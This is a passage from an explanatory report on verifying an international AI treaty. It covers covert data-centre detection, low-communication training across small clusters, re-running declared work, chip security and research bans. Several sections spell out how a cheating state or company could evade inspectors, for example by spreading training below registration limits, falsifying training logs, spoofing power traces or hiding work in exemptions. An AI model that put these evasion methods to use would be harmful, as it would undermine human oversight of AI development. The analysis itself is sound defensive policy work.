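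Listening would work slightly better. Electrical transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the power supply. By the study's rough estimate, the whole cluster would be quieter than a single offshore wind turbine, and a floating microphone could hear it from about 5 to 20 kilometres away. Foreign navies would therefore usually have to enter the suspect state's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometres from the coast. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations produce the same hum, so identifying the source would probably require an underwater drone with sonar. Teague and colleagues suggest that a treaty could provide for such surveys, and that refusing them would itself be suspicious.

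Cameras can't see a capsule 30 metres underwater, and radar doesn't penetrate seawater. But satellites can monitor the shipyards that would build the capsules and the ships that lay the cables. Teague and colleagues assume there are 20 to 30 such shipyards in the world. There are about 60 cable-laying ships, of which perhaps 20 to 30 are suitable for large power cables. These ships carry transponders that report their position, and radar can find a ship that has switched its transponder off. Tracking the ships would not reveal a cable laid before monitoring began, although frequent repair trips might. Teague and colleagues conclude that a mine or a disguised factory would be a more likely choice, because technicians and deliveries can reach it without attracting attention.

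### Why one kind of evidence is not enough

Even an accurate sensor produces mostly false alarms when real violations are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that two of 2,000 candidate sites are covert data centres, and that a sensor detects 90% of covert sites and wrongly flags 5% of innocent ones. It will flag about 100 innocent sites and probably both covert ones, so a flagged site has less than a 2% chance of being a covert data centre.

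The table shows what happens if the analysts keep only the sites that also fail a second and third test, each as accurate as the first and independent of it.

| Tests failed | Innocent sites left | Real sites left, on average | Chance that a remaining site is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 1.8 | 2% |
| Two | 5 | 1.6 | 24% |
| Three | 0.25 | 1.5 | 85% |

Requiring more tests also lets more covert data centres escape detection. With three tests, each one has a 27% chance of passing at least one test and dropping off the list. Using the second test to decide where to look harder would make more sense than clearing every site that passes it.

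Koopmanschap and Barten also assume, optimistically, that satellite images and power records are independent tests, but a cryptocurrency mine would look suspicious in both. Chip sales records or a tip from an employee would better distinguish the mine from a covert AI project, and a short-notice inspection could settle the question.

The problem gets worse as the sites get smaller. A search for sites of 100 H100e might have a million candidates, and the same sensor would wrongly flag about 50,000 of them.

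### Training over the internet

A covert project could avoid large sites if it could train one model across many small ones. Until recently this was impractical because the chips have to communicate so often. In the usual method, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and processes different data. After every batch, the groups combine their proposed changes to the weights to keep the copies identical. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, chips may exchange updates several times a second.

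Each exchange involves roughly one number for every weight in the model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long it would take to train a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, if the sites had ordinary home connections that upload 60 megabits per second. One exchange would take about eight days, and the training run needs around 235,000 exchanges, so it would last about 5,000 years.

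Low-communication training reduces both the number of exchanges between sites and their size. In DiLoCo, a 2023 method, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before combining results with the others. This cuts traffic by a factor of up to 500 with little loss of quality. Developers can also compress the updates, for instance by rounding the numbers or sending only the largest changes. However, the copies diverge between exchanges, and the loss of quality grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight wastes about a third of the computing. If the trend continued, a network of 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing as a single data centre to produce an equally good model.

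*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the run of this kind that used the most computing among those in the published research MIRI reviewed in spring 2026. The model has 72 billion weights, and training it took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) reports that about 20 participants were active at a time, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips. 0G Labs (2026) says it trained a model with 107 billion weights in July 2025, and Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* reports one with 100 billion, but the number of weights alone does not show how much computing a run used. *Agora* (2026) reports that a run open to anyone on the internet produced a smaller model in May and June 2026, using 3.08 × 10²² FLOP.

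These runs are tiny compared with those of today's leading models, which take roughly 2,000 times as much computing as Covenant-72B, but they are large by the standards of MIRI's treaty. The run in *Agora* used three times the amount that would require approval, and Covenant-72B used almost half the amount that would make a new model illegal. The Covenant participants would still have had to register, because eight B200s equal about 18 H100e, just over the limit of 16.

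Epoch AI doubts that training over the internet will catch up with the frontier this decade. Such runs have grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training, but it expects them to run short of chips before they reach a technical limit. It compares them with Folding@home, a network of computers lent by volunteers to study proteins, which at its peak could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. A network as valuable as all the world's Bitcoin equipment could reach about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

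This is more reassuring about volunteers than about governments, because a state would not need to recruit anyone. A state could also violate a ban with a model smaller than the largest lawful ones of 2026. A network the size of Folding@home would reach about twenty times MIRI's ceiling for new models.

Large companies may also spread their training across sites to get enough power. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10 GW run divided among about a dozen sites because no single place could supply that much. Each site would still be enormous, so dividing training this way does little to weaken satellite monitoring.

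### MIRI's simulation and the memory limit

MIRI's treaty already prohibited unregistered networks of this kind, but violations could be hard to prove. If inspectors found one small cluster, its owner could deny that it was part of a larger network. In April 2026, MIRI published a simulation of how far someone could get with clusters that each stayed below the registration limit. The following month, Rahman (2026) gave a fuller account in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*

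The simulation assumes home-quality internet connections and a training run of up to two years. Researchers have measured in smaller experiments how much efficiency is lost to infrequent exchanges, compressed updates and averaging many copies, and the simulation multiplies together the fractions that remain. If these were 90%, 99% and 50%, for example, the network's computing would be worth about 45% of the same amount in one data centre.

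Rahman estimates that this method would let someone train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP on less than $2 million of hardware, 10²⁵ FLOP on about $31 million and 10²⁶ FLOP on $3.8 billion. The 10²⁶ FLOP run would produce a model only about as good as one from a well-designed run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Memory has a large effect on these results. Each site normally must hold a complete copy of the model in its chips' fast memory, and some older chips have a lot of memory relative to their speed. A cluster could therefore stay within 16 H100e while having more than three times the memory of 16 H100s. MIRI's amendment closes this gap by requiring registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s with 80 GB each. Ordinary research workstations and a standard eight-chip server would stay below the limit. Someone trying to train a large model in secret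 would have to settle for a smaller one, which wastes computing power, or divide each copy among several sites, which requires more communication.

MIRI claims that, under the amendment, secretly training a frontier-scale model would cost nearly twice as much and require five times as many sites. The May paper also gives the fivefold increase in sites, but estimates that a 10²⁵ FLOP model would cost only about 50% more. Neither cost increase would stop a government that was already willing to spend $31 million.

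The number of sites probably matters more. For illustration, if each site independently had a 2% chance of being discovered during the run, the authorities would have a 45% chance of finding at least one of 30 sites and a 95% chance of finding at least one of 150. Finding one site might not expose the rest. Some training methods can also continue after losing a site, so Rahman recommends inspecting the whole suspected network at once.

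The amendment helps much less with smaller violations. A model trained with just over 10²⁴ FLOP fits within the new memory limit, and training it took only a handful of sites in the simulation. Even the 10²⁶ FLOP run in the May paper uses fewer than 5,000 sites. MIRI argues that a secret network would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and that somebody would surely talk. This argument is convincing for a project trying to match the frontier, but weak for one trying to go slightly over the treaty's limit.

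The large-scale estimates are also uncertain. Rahman took the main loss figures from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion weights, then extrapolated them to as many as 250 times more copies. Covenant-72B, the one check at an intermediate size, did better than the simulation originally assumed. But Rahman also assumes that the project has unlimited good training data and will risk discovery for two years, which could make covert training look easier than it is. The finding that small clusters can pass 10²⁴ FLOP is much more certain than the estimated price of reaching 10²⁶ FLOP.

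Monitoring internet traffic would not help much, because a network of small sites could exceed 10²⁵ FLOP in total while each site used less than 40 megabits per second, which is below the average American home's upload speed. Rahman rates traffic monitoring as very weak against any violator. His highest rating against a state is only "medium", which he gives to inspections, the memory limit and a chip registry with location checks.

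### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart anticipated much of this in 2024. They considered 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centres. Each would draw about 6 MW, which seems to be too little for satellites to detect reliably, and they thought a state that had the chips could probably hide all 20 sites. If dividing the work made training 30% more expensive, a government determined to cheat could easily afford it. This is largely why they prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings.

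They also argue that chips are closer to what the treaty is meant to control. A rule covering every data centre above 5 MW would send foreign inspectors into hundreds or thousands of buildings, most of which have no AI chips and some of which run classified government networks. Once inside, the inspectors would look for AI chips anyway. By contrast, Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that matter for making those chips.

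Outsiders learned who owned most of the world's frontier AI chips well before they learned where the chips were. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips (78%) to the company that owned them, but at that time had identified the buildings that housed only 15%. Its coverage of buildings has since improved.

Scher and Thiergart still want governments to monitor data centre construction, because tracking chips from the factory would miss any that someone hid before the agreement or that a country left out of its production figures. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if the tracking of new chips worked perfectly, governments would need to search for hidden sites only when the agreement began. In practice, searching would remain useful after that even if it reliably found only large sites, because it would force a covert project to scatter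 its chips, which would waste some of their computing power and mean that more people knew about the project.

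## Checking what declared data centres are used for

A registered chip can still be used for a banned training run. If a declared site with 100,000 H100e diverted 1% of its capacity to such a run, the run would pass MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days, without a new building or a noticeably larger electricity bill. The rest of the site could keep answering customers' questions. A host government that controlled the schedule at an international project's data centre could add its own training run, which would look like all the others from outside the building.

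Chip-use verification means checking that known chips run only permitted work. Under MIRI's treaty, inspectors would mostly need to distinguish training a new model from running an existing one. Scher and colleagues consider this much easier than detecting whether a running model is doing dangerous work, such as AI research. In August 2025 they could largely set the harder problem aside because the models of the time did not obviously seem able to advance AI research by much, but it is no longer safe to assume this of current models.

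### Four claims to verify

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, mostly at the research organisation RAND, proposes that owners of large clusters declare what they own and what they run on it. Inspectors would then verify that the declared uses are accurate and comply with the rules, that the known clusters did nothing else, and that no hidden clusters exist.

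Suppose a company reports that it spent March training a medical model. It could still have broken the rules in several ways. It may have trained something else. It may have trained the medical model on forbidden data and said so, hoping that nobody would read the declaration closely. It may have finished in two weeks and left the rest of the month's work out of the report. Or it may have done forbidden work in a different building, which chip tracking and searches for hidden sites are meant to detect.

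A cheat will choose whichever of these is least likely to be noticed, so Baker and colleagues think the whole system is about as good as its weakest check. A cheat could also split a violation into parts, each too small to notice. They suggest allowing for this by setting the limit for each check at, say, half the overall limit.

Their methods are meant for work that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months, roughly ten times MIRI's ceiling for a new model. A system could therefore meet their standard and still miss runs that MIRI would ban.

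### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check all four claims without the others.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | The chip signs a record of what it ran | Some chips have such features, but attackers have often broken similar ones |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data moving between chips | Suitable taps may not exist yet, and nobody has a complete way to analyse the data |
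| Physical sensors | Meters measure power and heat, while trusted chips re-run samples of work | Simple sensors exist, but the analysis has unsolved problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations to inspectors | Could start soon, but depend on how many staff know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon, but staff may lie successfully |
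| National intelligence | Governments use spies, intercepts and hacking | Already in use, but other countries can't easily check the findings |

The layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

Others are more hopeful about the timing. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think separate monitoring hardware might take as little as several months of focused effort to design, build and install. But overall, they judge that rules on computing in data centres can't be verified today and would become verifiable after five years of serious work. Astral Codex Ten says the technology for Plan A would take one to two years.

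Sources also disagree about how much detail inspectors need. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the division of computing between training and running models as something that can be verified now or in the near future. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay proposing a verification system for countries that distrust each other, argues that such totals reveal little about compliance. They would be very useful for confirming that a site permitted only to run finished models does no training, but almost useless for the international project's own sites, where training is allowed.

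### Switching chips off and limiting their links

The simplest way to stop a chip from doing forbidden work is to turn it off. Under MIRI's draft, if the technical body can't be sure enough what a cluster is doing, the owner must power it down and inspectors must keep confirming that it stays off. Electricity meters, cameras and seals could do most of the checking. The owner loses all use of the chips, and so has a good reason to accept closer monitoring instead.

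Owners could probably defeat today's remote monitoring, so Scher and colleagues expect that, until it improves, chips would have to be either monitored continuously on site or switched off. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission provides a precedent for keeping inspectors at a private business, with two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant.

A less drastic method is to slow the connections between chips. Chips exchange far more data when training a model than when running a finished one, which mostly involves receiving questions and sending back answers. For example, an update to a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, is a terabyte. A rack (a cabinet of closely connected chips) could send it in a second over a link of one terabyte per second. At ten megabytes per second, which may be enough for text conversations with customers, sending it would take about 28 hours.

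MIRI's draft lets the technical body impose limits like this, and Plan A would remove the fast network between racks. Inspectors would need to see only the cables and traffic volumes, so the owner would reveal few secrets. But the limit would also interfere with permitted training, so it would suit sites that only run existing models. It works less well against training methods that need little communication.

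### Recording and re-running work

A network tap copies some of the data that chips exchange, so that inspectors can compare it with the work the owner has declared. Baker and colleagues explain that tapping the links between individual chips would reveal the most but require redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the data centre. Links between servers are easier to tap but reveal less. They carry around 100 gigabytes per second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so a tap could keep only a random sample. If the traffic is encrypted, inspectors also need the keys. Nobody yet knows how to prove from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared program.

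Inspectors can avoid some of this analysis by repeating parts of the declared work:

1. The developer saves the model's weights at regular intervals during training, along with the code and data for each segment of the run.
2. For each file, the developer gives the inspectors a cryptographic commitment, a short string calculated from the file. It does not reveal the contents, but it would no longer match if anyone changed them.
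3. The inspectors choose segments at random.
4. Trusted chips start from the weights saved at the beginning of a segment, repeat the training, and compare the result with the weights saved at the end.

At a site that runs finished models, the inspectors would re-run a sample of customers' requests instead.

The sample can be small, and the arithmetic is the same as for false sales records. If, for example, 0.1% of the segments contain prohibited work and re-running such a segment always exposes it, 3,000 random segments have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of including at least one. That chance is practically the same whether the site completed a million segments or a billion.

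However, a banned run of a given size is a smaller share of the work at a bigger site. The table shows how many segments inspectors must re-run for a 95% chance of finding one banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP. It assumes equal segments, three months of work, and chips running at 40% of their maximum speed.

| H100s at the site | Total work (FLOP) | Share taken by the banned run | Segments to re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
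| 3,200 | 10²⁵ | 10% | 29 |
| 32,000 | 10²⁶ | 1% | 300 |
| 320,000 | 10²⁷ | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 3.2 million | 10²⁸ | 0.01% | 30,000 |

An international project with millions of chips would need the largest sample. Checking even 30,000 segments could be feasible if each were short, but the calculation depends on several assumptions that a cheat would try to undermine.

### How re-running can fail

A false log may pass a re-run, because re-running shows only that the declared inputs lead to the declared results. For example, a developer could join segments from two different training runs and present them as one. Every segment would reproduce correctly despite the false join. If a log of 10,000 segments had one false join, a random sample of 300 would have only a 3% chance of including it. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest running tests that take little compute on every segment, as well as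 re-running a few. A developer could also write code that appears to train a model but copies in weights prepared earlier.

One defence is to set the initial weights and the order of the training data with random numbers that the developer can't control. Another is to check that each saved version of the model has memorised some of the data it has just processed. Researchers have run only limited tests of these defences. Developers can't randomise the data order in advance when the model generates its own data during training, as often happens in reinforcement learning.

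The sampling must also be random. If developers can predict which segments the inspectors will choose, they can report those truthfully and falsify others, so they must hand over the commitments before the draw. An exemption for sensitive work would be just as damaging, because an owner who could withhold even 1% of segments as too secret to re-run would presumably put any prohibited work in that 1%.

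Re-running can't detect work that the owner leaves out of the log. To find it, Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting, or comparing the computing a site has used with the amount its declared work needed. Suppose a log lists training runs that add up to 10²⁴ FLOP. H100s at 50% of their maximum speed would need about 560,000 chip-hours for this. If the meters show 700,000 chip-hours of activity, the other 140,000 would be enough for 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP of secret training, well above MIRI's ceiling for further training of an existing model. But an honest operator whose software reached only 40% of the maximum speed would also have needed about 700,000 chip-hours for the declared runs.

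Inspectors could try to work out what each chip is running by recording its power use in detail, since different programs produce different patterns. This might be unreliable. In 2026, a reader reviewing Plan A's verification proposals asked an AI model to write a training program whose power use would trace the outline of a reclining man, and the model did a decent job. Every calculation was a real part of the training, and the program controlled the power by changing the order and size of the steps. Power records are therefore weak evidence of what a determined cheat was doing with a chip, though they are good evidence that it was on.

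An honest operator's work can also fail a re-run. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant figures, 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 comes to 1.00 if the computer adds from left to right, and 1.01 if it adds the two small numbers first. AI chips split long sums into many parts and may combine them in a different order each time. Inspectors who insist on an exact match will therefore accuse honest operators, but if they accept close results, a cheat could use the tolerance to hide extra work or smuggle out information.

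Developers can solve this with software that always adds numbers in the same order. Thinking Machines, an AI company, reports that this reduces performance by 5%, and DeepSeek describes its own loss as minimal. But the whole system has to be consistent, including the chip maker's libraries and the code that loads the data, and an update to any part can stop the results from matching. This seems manageable for a company that serves one fixed model to its customers, but much harder for a laboratory that changes its software every day.

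### Chips that report on themselves

Chips could keep their own records. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. This software could sign a certificate for each job, showing which code and data produced a model. A stricter version would block any job that broke the rules. With a trustworthy certificate, inspectors could see directly what a chip did instead of inferring it from taps and meters.

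Current chips are probably not secure enough for this. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who used a laptop to break an Intel security module in 2020. Intel reported that in 2024 people found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of the relevant technology. The government under inspection may also control the company that designed the chips.

Better chips would be expensive and slow to arrive. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that developing features able to withstand a competent government afraid of being caught would take two to five years. More than a year later, they knew of no significant progress. Separate monitoring devices avoid some of these problems because they can be simple, open to inspection by both sides, and attached to existing chips.

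### MIRI's list of approved techniques

Permitted training needs a different kind of check. For training above 10²² FLOP, MIRI's draft would allow only techniques on an approved list, the AI Technique Whitelist. The list covers model design, training algorithms, how developers select or generate data, and other methods that change the weights, but not ways of prompting a finished model.

Before a run starts, the developer would have to submit all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would check that the code uses only techniques on the list, and the run would need their approval. The developer could make small changes during training if the technical body had approved them in advance. The technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

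The list would also help enforce the ban on research. Scher and colleagues would treat an unfamiliar technique in a declared run as evidence that someone had done prohibited research. A developer who secretly found a much more efficient algorithm could not use it at a declared site without risking exposure.

Inspectors could miss a new technique if the developer's code is unclear. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to divide training code into standard parts. One part measures the model's error, another calculates how to change the weights to reduce it, and a third makes the change. Inspectors could run each part in isolation and replace the calculation with their own version to see whether the results agree. This would leave developers much less code in which to hide anything.

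The paperwork could be a serious problem. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, a site with 100,000 H100e could complete a run of 10²² FLOP in under two minutes, so one busy data centre could need hundreds of approvals a day. The technical body could approve categories such as medical models by default, but every exemption would need its own checks. Adding a technique to the list would also be slow if the United States and China disagreed, since either could veto it.

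### Checking without seeing secrets

Anyone re-running a piece of work needs the model's weights, the developer's code, and the training data or customers' messages. A rival could use all of these, and some sites also hold military secrets. MIRI's draft forbids inspectors from taking data or storage devices out of the building, but they could still leave with ideas they remember.

Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties would build, maintain and guard together. The country under inspection would first produce cryptographic commitments to its work at its own sites. It would then send the real files, encrypted, to the neutral data centre, where computers would confirm that the files matched the commitments. The other country would supply its tests, which could also be secret, and only the results would leave the data centre.

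The commitments could come from confidential computing, a feature of some current chips that keeps data private during a calculation and certifies which program ran. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this for safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Alternatively, new network hardware could produce commitments to all the traffic at a site. Harack and colleagues suggest using both, so that the system would still work if one had a flaw. They acknowledge that the cost and difficulty of the network hardware are largely unknown, and that the neutral data centre also needs more research.

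Even a very slow leak from such a place could matter. Naci Cankaya, who works on verification methods, estimates that physical isolation could limit secret transmissions to kilobits per second at less than 1% of the cost of the main data centre. At one kilobit per second, stealing a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but stealing a ten-kilobyte description of a new algorithm would take 80 seconds. Limiting the output to "pass" or "fail" would help, as long as inspectors couldn't ask tens of thousands of carefully chosen questions.

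Some countries may refuse to send their most sensitive files to another building, however secure. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a design in which confidential data would never leave the monitored site, even in encrypted form. Baker and colleagues describe how a small trusted cluster might work, with inspectors supplying and securing the chips while the inspected country guards the room around them, blocks radio signals and controls everything that goes out.

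A permanent ban might not need anything so elaborate. *Notes on software-based compute usage verification* suggests putting the chips in a data centre in Greenland, where an American and a Chinese technician would work together to set up each chip to run a fixed model. This would be much simpler than proving what chips in a rival's building are doing. However, it would suit a halt like the one MIRI proposes better than an international project that keeps training new models. Both countries would also have to trust Greenland with their chips.

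Military sites are the hardest case. MIRI's draft would let sensitive sites rely more on automated checks and give foreign inspectors less access. Governments would probably insist on this, but it would give them a reason to classify any data centre they did not want inspected. Scher and colleagues admit that other countries might consider the arrangement unfair.

### Open questions about Plan A

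Plan A would move chips to licensed data centres, called "whitesites", that the other country's auditors could inspect. After the plan appeared in July 2026, the reader who made the power-use demonstration posted a list of open questions about how it would stop these sites from training models. The reader described the notes as non-expert, but one of the plan's authors answered them in detail and conceded several points.

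The reader aimed to make training on monitored chips 1,000 times slower. Slowing them further would achieve little, because even at the optimistic end of the AI Futures Project's range, 0.1% of the world's AI computing power stays hidden. Limiting the links between racks might slow training far less than this. The reader considered a model with a trillion weights and a limit of ten megabytes per second for each rack, assuming that the low-communication method behind Covenant-72B would still work at that scale. Each rack would train for five minutes and then spend about 46 minutes sending its update, so training would be only about ten times slower than normal. The true slowdown could be much greater, because nobody has tested the method with the thousands of racks that a frontier run would need.

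The author agreed that outgoing traffic was the main concern but added that incoming traffic was also a problem. A monitored cluster could generate data for a hidden one a thousandth of its size, which would do the training and send the improved weights back. This would be easier at a data centre that processes video for robots or for AI agents, because it would need a fast incoming connection.

Regularly erasing each rack's memory and reloading only approved weights could stop a forbidden update from building up. The reader thought this would have to happen more than once a day, but in an early test by the engineering firm Amodo Design, a provable wipe took about 24 hours and seemed to leave more than 100 terabytes untouched. The author was surprised by the 24-hour figure and promised to look into it, and suggested that keeping storage drives outside the racks might cut the time to about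 43 minutes.

The reader also asked how inspectors who re-ran a program would know whether it was training a model or just running one. A mathematical result called Rice's theorem shows that no method can answer this correctly for every program. The author replied that inspectors wouldn't need such a method, because Plan A would permit only approved programs with approved weights, and inspectors could compare what they found with the list. This is a good answer for sites that run finished models, but it doesn't help at sites allowed to train new ones.

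A proposal by Daniel Reuter and colleagues might make it unnecessary to read the program. Each piece of work would have to be reproducible from fixed weights and code, with only a small amount of extra data and computing. Answering a question a million tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) takes about two megabytes of input. Training on a trillion tokens would take about a million times as much data and computing, so it would be very hard to disguise as a series of answers. The author called the proposal very promising, but the reader had not yet worked out whether it solved the problem.

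The reader worried that a computer trusted by the inspectors could leak customers' data and unpublished algorithms when it re-ran their work. The author agreed that this could be a problem, though less so in the default version of Plan A, which would make most research public anyway.

Zero-knowledge proofs are a mathematical technique for proving that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the private data involved. In the reader's tests on tiny models, producing a proof took more than a million times as long as the original calculation. Most people have therefore dismissed the technique as requiring too much computing. The reader pointed out that a site could use 0.1% of its computing to prove one randomly chosen token in every billion. The author admitted overlooking this, but warned that designers of such proofs have sometimes made errors that let false statements pass.

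The reader first estimated that a cheater could smuggle out only a few gigabytes before probably being caught, then raised this to tens of terabytes after finding a mistake. The reader still thought this was "not too bad", which seems optimistic, since the weights of a trillion-parameter model can fit in one terabyte.

Much of the engineering has not started. Amodo Design, which is building prototypes for Plan A, reviewed 17 pieces of work needed for its system of taps and re-running. It rated four as active, six as not started and seven as not on track.

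## Detecting prohibited research that needs little computing power

A covert project can try out an idea for better training on far fewer chips than it needs to train a dangerous model. The researchers who invented the transformer tested it on one machine with eight chips, and all the experiments in their 2017 paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s running at 40% of its maximum speed could repeat them in under two hours. Neighbours would notice nothing odd about the building or its electricity use, and the result would fit in a short file that the researchers could send anywhere.

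MIRI's treaty would also control some kinds of research, which it calls "restricted research", because better algorithms let a covert project do more with its hidden chips. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no alternative. They worry about steady progress and sudden jumps in algorithms, and also about entirely different approaches to AI that might need so little computing power that limits on chips would hardly matter.

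### How much computing new ideas have needed

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much computing researchers used to develop 36 innovations. Developers used each innovation in the initial training of Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, or one of three earlier models in the same families. For each innovation, Barnett added up the FLOP used to train every model in the paper that introduced it and noted the combined speed of the chips.

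The table gives five examples. The last column is an illustration, again assuming that the chips run at 40% of their maximum speed.

| Innovation | Purpose | FLOP | Hardware | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | Basic design of modern language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.1 H100e | 2 hours |
| ZeRO (2019) | Spreads a model's memory needs over many chips | Negligible | 51 H100e | Cluster too small |
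| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up a central calculation in the transformer | 6 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 H100e | 27 hours |
| FP8-LM (2023) | Trains models with 8-bit numbers | 1.1 × 10²³ | 16 H100e | 6 months |
| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Trains models to predict several tokens at once | 3.9 × 10²³ | Not reported | 2 years |

Of the 36 innovations, 24 took less than 10²² FLOP, the threshold above which MIRI proposes requiring approval for training runs. A MIRI researcher concluded from this study that chip controls alone would block only about a third of algorithmic innovation.

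Barnett also says that about two-thirds of the innovations used less computing power than 16 H100s, but the evidence for this is weaker. He found hardware figures for only 23 of the 36 innovations, and 15 of those (65%) fall below that threshold. One is below it by 0.1%, and two others are above it by less than 3%. The 13 without a figure include most of the innovations that needed a lot of computing power. If all 13 needed more than 16 H100s, the share below the threshold would be 42%. However, researchers could do many of the larger experiments on a small cluster by letting it run for longer.

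Recent innovations have also taken more computing power to develop. Seven of the eight from 2024 took more than 10²² FLOP, compared with five of the 28 earlier ones. Barnett estimates that, excluding innovations that needed almost no FLOP, the computing power used for each has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued until 2028, the median innovation would take about 10²⁴ FLOP, and the median amount of hardware used would be about 1,000 H100s. Limits on chips might then slow research considerably.

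Developing these innovations took more computing power than Barnett's figures indicate, because papers rarely report failed experiments and other researchers often did the large-scale testing later. But the researchers had plenty of computing power and little reason to use less. Barnett expects that under a strict limit they would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for ideas that suit small clusters. The study leaves out innovations that companies kept secret and methods, such as reinforcement learning, that developers apply after the initial training. Two-thirds is therefore a reasonable estimate of the share of innovations that came from small experiments up to about 2023, but it probably overstates how easily researchers could make today's discoveries on 16 chips.

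### Whether an idea works at scale

An idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so developers normally test it on increasingly large models before relying on it. MIRI's list of approved techniques would stop anyone from testing a new method above 10²² FLOP on monitored chips. A covert project would have to run those larger tests on its hidden chips, which would leave fewer for its main training run.

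Some of the most valuable ideas, including the transformer, also help mainly at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* accounts for a 3,360-fold improvement in efficiency by 2023, to which the transformer contributed 352-fold. A further 3.7-fold came from the 2022 "Chinchilla" result, which showed that developers should increase training data in step with model size. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. For small training runs, the paper estimates that all the progress from 2012 to 2023 was less than 100-fold, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold that did not allow for scale.

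Large discoveries do not always take large experiments. In Barnett's catalogue, the Chinchilla result took about 10²³ FLOP, ten times MIRI's approval threshold, but the far more valuable transformer took 4 × 10¹⁹. A few people with 16 chips might therefore find something as important as the transformer but be unable to exploit it. A government with hundreds of thousands of hidden chips could exploit it immediately, so the need for many chips to exploit a discovery is a much better defence against small groups than against states.

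Other improvements help at every size. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) found that combining them in small language models gave the same benefit as using up to 3.5 times as much computing power. At a threefold improvement per year, that is slightly more than a year of progress.

### Deciding which research to ban

MIRI's draft restricts four kinds of research:

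- better ways of training general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its abilities or reduce the computing it needs
- methods of training across many sites that would help people avoid monitoring
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or materials science, would stay legal if it did not advance general abilities. An international office would divide restricted research into prohibited work and "controlled" work, which could continue under monitoring. It would also answer researchers' questions and update the categories as the science changed.

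An earlier draft, *Article VIII*, appeared on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligence. It covered any improvement in the methods behind frontier models that made them more capable or more efficient to develop or use, as well as all research into types of AI other than machine learning. The newer version is narrower, but it depends on words such as "materially" and "significantly", which governments could interpret very differently. A MIRI researcher has admitted that the group does not yet have a good, specific definition and has not settled on an overall approach to verification.

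Exempting applications from the ban is difficult because general methods often come from narrow work. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 both use byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting words into pieces. Barnett traces this method to a 2016 paper on translating rare words. An official who read that paper at the time would probably have classed it as harmless translation research.

The draft would also forbid governments from funding, hosting, teaching or publishing prohibited research, or allowing others to do so. These rules are partly meant to cover projects split between countries. If a company in one country hired a researcher in another to operate chips in a third, all three governments would be required to stop it.

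Scher and colleagues suggest starting with rules on publication and funding, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Such rules could end most open work on banned topics without monitoring individuals. The US government has used similar powers under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets agencies forbid inventors to disclose or even use their inventions. Officials have issued hundreds of these orders for patents related to cryptography. MIRI's draft would also set up a secure way for researchers to report dangerous discoveries made by accident.

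A covert project has its own money and does not want to publish, so these rules would affect it mainly by cutting it off from other people's ideas. They would also deprive inspectors of some evidence. Barnett could reconstruct how researchers developed 36 techniques only because the researchers had published their methods and, in many cases, details of the hardware they used. If all such work went unpublished, inspectors would have much less of this evidence.

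### Auditors, interviews and key people

Under MIRI's plan, the United States and China would place auditors inside high-risk organisations, especially companies that used to do AI research. A MIRI researcher gives the example of OpenAI becoming a company that only builds products from existing models. A few auditors would have enough access to confirm that it was not developing better models.

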